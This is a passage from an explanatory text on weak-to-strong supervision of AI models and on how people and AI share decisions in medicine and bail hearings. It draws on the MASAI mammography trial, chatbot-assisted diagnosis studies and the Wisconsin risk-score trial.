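The method did worst at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result because developers use such predictions as the reward when training chatbots.

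These experiments also show that a student's agreement with its supervisor can be a misleading measure of its accuracy. In a few of the most successful cases, the student was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor, like the network in the opening example. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have increased the recovered share by about 5 points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding the peak required correct answers, which developers would not have for a task beyond human ability.

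It may also be harder for a network to surpass human teachers than to surpass small models. Burns and colleagues warn that a future network may imitate human mistakes more easily because it will have learned so much about how people behave. Their student networks had also been trained on text by people who were already good at these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

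A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit how well the student can do, and that too much training on the supervisor's labels harms the student's performance. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Under those assumptions, disagreement is a sign of improvement, but developers without correct answers would have trouble confirming that the assumptions hold.

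## Putting the procedure to work among people

A clinic that buys a network usually uses it alongside its staff rather than to replace anyone outright. A radiologist may see the network's score before she decides, or the network may select which scans a second radiologist reads. The combination of people and network can perform better than either would alone, worse than either, or somewhere in between.

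Suppose a doctor and a network separately diagnose the same 100 patients:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 5 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 5 |

The doctor alone is right for 75 patients, and the network for 90. If she sees the network's answers and always chooses correctly when only one of them is right, she will be right for 95. Suppose instead that she accepts the network's answer for 10 of the 20 patients where only it is right, and keeps her own for four of the five where only she is right. She is then right for 84, nine more than she would be alone and six fewer than the network. To beat the network, she has to keep her own answer in more of the cases where only she is right than she rejects the network's in cases where only it is right.

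### Ways to divide the work

A clinic can let the machine decide alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist checking its answers. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. A clinic can also let the machine decide only the easiest cases. More than 99% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays) show no cancer, and *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers letting a program clear those with extremely low risk, so that no radiologist reads them. If the program clears a cancer by mistake, nobody will notice until the woman has symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

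When a machine only advises, a person makes the decision and may have information that the machine lacks. But she still has to examine every case, so the advice saves little time.

The network can also pass the cases it is unsure about to a person. Suppose it is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and right about 98% of those, but right about only 70% of the other 200. Alone, it gets 784 + 140 = 924 right. If it passes the 200 to a specialist who is right about 80% of them, the total rises to 944. If she is right about only 65% of them, the total is 914, which is worse than the network alone. The clinic therefore has to measure her accuracy on the cases she would receive, rather than rely on her average over all cases.

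Finally, the machine can sort cases by how much human attention they need. The same program can give quite different results depending on how it is used. *GEMINI*, a British screening study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a program as an additional reader. This found more cancers but increased the workload by 6% and the number of women called back by 11.3%. In a simulation, using the program to choose which scans could skip a second human reading cut the workload by 44% and callbacks by 5.8%, but missed one cancer that routine reading had found. Another version of this sorting cut the workload by 37% and missed none.

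### The MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers observed how radiologists behaved when using a program, whereas simulations rely on guesses about this. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this standard double reading or to reading with a program called Transpara. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis.

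*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the sorting worked. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see as they read. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to look at the images before turning the marks on. They had instructions to call back women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

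The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* reading. Together, the two papers give these figures:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
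| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the scores. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The radiologists often overruled the program, calling back only 38.9% of the women in its top risk group. Hernström and colleagues credit this freedom to overrule the program with keeping false alarms down.

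Another screening programme might not get the same result. The trial covered one round of screening with one AI program and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

### Why the trial does not prove a 12% reduction

Interval cancers are breast cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. Readers missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others have grown since. MASAI removed most of the second readings, so the main worry was that readers would miss more cancers. The researchers therefore designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%.

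The interval cancer rate with AI was 12% lower than the standard rate (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Since 18% is within the 20% margin, the new method passed. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1.

The two rates correspond to 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. Chance alone typically moves such a difference by about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 41% of the time. Even if AI does reduce interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 560,000 women to have an even chance of showing it.

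Some coverage treated the reduction as established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. But the researchers said the study "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, and an expert panel describes the reduction as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A modest reduction is still the best guess, and the trial is good evidence against a large increase.

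The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (*P* = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, which gives 338 / 420 with AI and 262 / 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these are probably cancers that standard reading would have found one or two screening rounds later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those, which doctors call overdiagnosis, only exposes women to needless treatment.

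The types of cancer give mixed evidence. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, though none of the 23 was a ductal cancer of the lowest grade. The other 53 were invasive, and according to Hernström and colleagues' figures, 33 of those were grade I, whose cells look least abnormal. But radiologists with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six without it. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds should help, because if the program mostly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in the next round.

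### Doctors with a chatbot

A chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated case is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram, which a radiologist can check by looking at the spot. In the trial that supplied the doctors' scores on six unpublished cases for the tests of o1-preview, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to use ordinary reference works either alone or with GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the chatbot and 76% with it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the whole case and a carefully prepared prompt.

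Doctors with GPT-4 therefore gained little from a program that outscored them by about 16 points. All 22 surviving transcripts show that they did use it. They may have rejected good answers, or their questions may have got worse answers than the researchers' prompt did, but the trial didn't measure which.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a more structured arrangement with 70 doctors, using the same six cases and scoring scheme. The doctors pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the chatbot's opinion first. The other group answered on their own, and the chatbot then wrote a comparison of the two opinions that set out where they disagreed. The first group scored 85% on average. The second group averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the chatbot's comparison.

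This suggests that much of the trouble in Goh's trial came from how the doctors used the chatbot, although the two trials also differed in their doctors and in the version of GPT-4. The doctors who answered first also got a second look at each case, which could have raised their scores a little without any advice. Even with this arrangement, the doctors did not outscore the chatbot, which averaged 87% alone in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract. The difference between the doctors and the chatbot was not statistically significant. A hospital could read the trial as a success for collaboration or as a sign that the doctors mostly moved towards the chatbot's answers.

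The chatbot's opinion also seemed to move towards the doctors'. The researchers had told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, it did not always do so. If a second opinion depends on the first, agreement between them is weaker evidence that both are right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to decide what to do next in five cases, with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The doctors who had it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

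### Combinations across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The opening example of 100 patients suggests why. When the network is much more accurate than the doctor, it is right in most of their disagreements, so she loses more by rejecting its correct answers than she gains by correcting its errors.

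These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most current chatbots, and their tasks and tools vary so much that the average result predicts little about a particular clinic. The right comparison also depends on who could make the decision. If a doctor will make it regardless, the clinic needs to know whether the machine's advice improves her decisions. Whether her involvement makes the machine's decisions worse matters only if the clinic could let the machine decide alone.

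### Judges with a risk score

The bail simulation in New York estimated what a model could achieve if judges always followed it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges could ignore the advice. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is a fixed formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. The judge received the scores and recommendation only in a random selection of hearings.

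The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of 943 hearings without the tool and in 24.5% of 948 hearings with it, so the advice had some influence. But the tool hardly changed the share of defendants who had to post cash bail (25.2% without it and 25.6% with it) or the share of wrong decisions.

A decision counts as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because of selective labels, but the trial can still compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number *N* would appear in court if released without a deposit. Without the tool, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 appear and 150 do not, so there are 150 + (*N* − 600) mistakes. With the tool, the judge also releases 750, but 620 appear and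 130 do not, so there are 130 + (*N* − 620) mistakes. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups, so it cancels, leaving about 40 fewer mistakes with the tool.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the tool every time would have led to more wrong decisions about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made. This result is not directly comparable to the New York simulation, in which the model did much better than the judges, because that simulation held the number of releases constant. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of hearings, far more often than the judge required it, and many of its mistakes were unnecessary bail. A different threshold or a formula that used more of the defendant's record might have made the tool look better. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against this tool's recommendations than against the idea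 that a learned ranking can be accurate.

### Following bad advice

People can follow a machine when they should not, which researchers call automation bias. In an experiment Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they thought was a new AI program. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

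Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, so the gap may overstate the harm from wrong ones. The program was also fictitious, its later suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, and no patient's care depended on the answers. If a real program gave wrong suggestions in 2% of cases, and very experienced radiologists were 37 points less accurate on those cases, their accuracy over all cases would fall by about 0.7 points. Good suggestions in the other 98% could easily outweigh that loss. The loss would matter more if the wrong suggestions were concentrated among cancers.

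A missing alert can also mislead readers. In a smaller study in Sánchez's review, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. Because this study included unaided reading, it shows harm more directly, but it had few readers and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

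Warning people about such errors may not be enough. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions for six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

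### Rejecting good advice

Goh's trial is the best-known evidence that doctors fail to use good advice, but it can't distinguish doctors who rejected a good answer from doctors who never got one. Everett's trial comes closer to doing so, because doctors in one group committed to their answers before they saw the chatbot's. Afterwards, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of the unchanged answers were probably already right, so 83 is not a count of rejections. To measure rejection, researchers would need to count the cases in which the chatbot was right and the doctor was wrong but did not change her answer.

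Rejecting a machine's advice is also often sensible. MASAI's radiologists did not call back about 400 of the 655 women in the top risk group. Calling them all back would have raised callbacks by more than a third, and many of the additional ones would probably have been false alarms. The Wisconsin judge disagreed with the tool in about a quarter of hearings, and on balance the judge's decisions were better than the tool's. A hospital that pressed its staff to agree with the machine more often would discourage useful overrides along with harmful ones.

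### Losing the skill

If a machine finds things for a specialist every day, she may become worse at finding them herself. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports their results from four Polish centres that had introduced a program to highlight possible growths. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the same group, working without the program, did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

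The patients weren't randomly assigned, so those examined without the program in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall persisted after a statistical adjustment for recorded differences, but that couldn't correct for unrecorded ones. Six months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. The study is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that AI makes doctors less skilled.

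Even if the loss of skill is real, patients examined with the program may still be better off. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, a similar program raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors' own skill would matter most when the program fails or is unavailable, or when the hospital relies on them to notice that the program has become worse. A hospital could guard against both problems by having doctors do some examinations without the program and tracking their results.

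### What to record

A trial measures how doctors and a network work together over a limited period, but this keeps changing after the trial ends. To notice the changes, a clinic should record the software version, score, threshold, doctor's decision and eventual outcome for every case. Where possible, it should also record what the doctor thought before she saw the score, because otherwise it can't distinguish a doctor who agrees with the network from one who has stopped examining the cases herself.

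The version matters because an update can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of a mammography program, which was used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A clinic that sends every score of 10 to two radiologists would still need to check how many healthy women now get that score too, even though the update looks like an improvement.

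Outcomes are the best evidence of a decline, but they arrive slowly. In MASAI, researchers had to follow women for at least two years to count interval cancers. A program's scores can show signs of a problem sooner. The makers of Transpara had set it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial it gave that score to only 7.2%, a gap the clinics could have seen within weeks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography program at 12 British sites revealed a distribution shift, and that the program needed new thresholds.

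In the screening clinic, the network flags 87 ill people and 495 healthy ones a year, or about 48 people a month. The monthly count would usually vary by chance between about 35 and 62. If a new scanner increased false alarms by half, the count would rise to about 69, and the clinic would probably notice in the first month. But if the scanner made the network miss 20 more ill people a year, the count would fall by fewer than two a month, which nobody could distinguish from chance variation. To catch such a decline, the clinic could regularly test the network on scans from the new machine with known diagnoses, including enough from ill people to measure sensitivity.

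### When the procedure changes its own evidence

A procedure's correct predictions can look wrong once people act on them. Suppose a hospital's network correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a dangerous complication, and treatment halves the risk. Without treatment, 30 of them would have the complication. Doctors see the scores and treat all 100, so only 15 do. When a calibration check compares the predicted 30% with the observed 15%, the network appears to overstate the risk twofold.

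If the hospital retrains the network on these records, the network will make the same mistake as the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. It will estimate this group's risk at 15%, and doctors who treat only patients above 20% will stop treating them. Recording who received treatment helps only if some patients with high scores went untreated, so that the hospital can compare them with those who were treated.

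The hospital can avoid this by hiding the score for a small random share of patients, much as the researchers in Wisconsin withheld the tool in some hearings. Doctors would treat those patients as they did before the hospital started using the network, and the hospital could use their outcomes to check whether the predictions are still accurate and whether the scores still help. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the scores help. Once a trial has shown that they save lives, hiding them means giving some patients worse care, and the hospital may have to compare different thresholds instead.

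Sorting creates a similar gap in the data. A clinic that adopts MASAI's arrangement gives most mammograms only one reading, so it no longer learns what a second radiologist would have found in them. It could send a random sample of these to a second reader. But if the first reader misses a visible cancer in one of every 1,000 low-scoring mammograms, 2,000 extra readings a year would find about two missed cancers, and the clinic would need many years to tell whether the rate had doubled.
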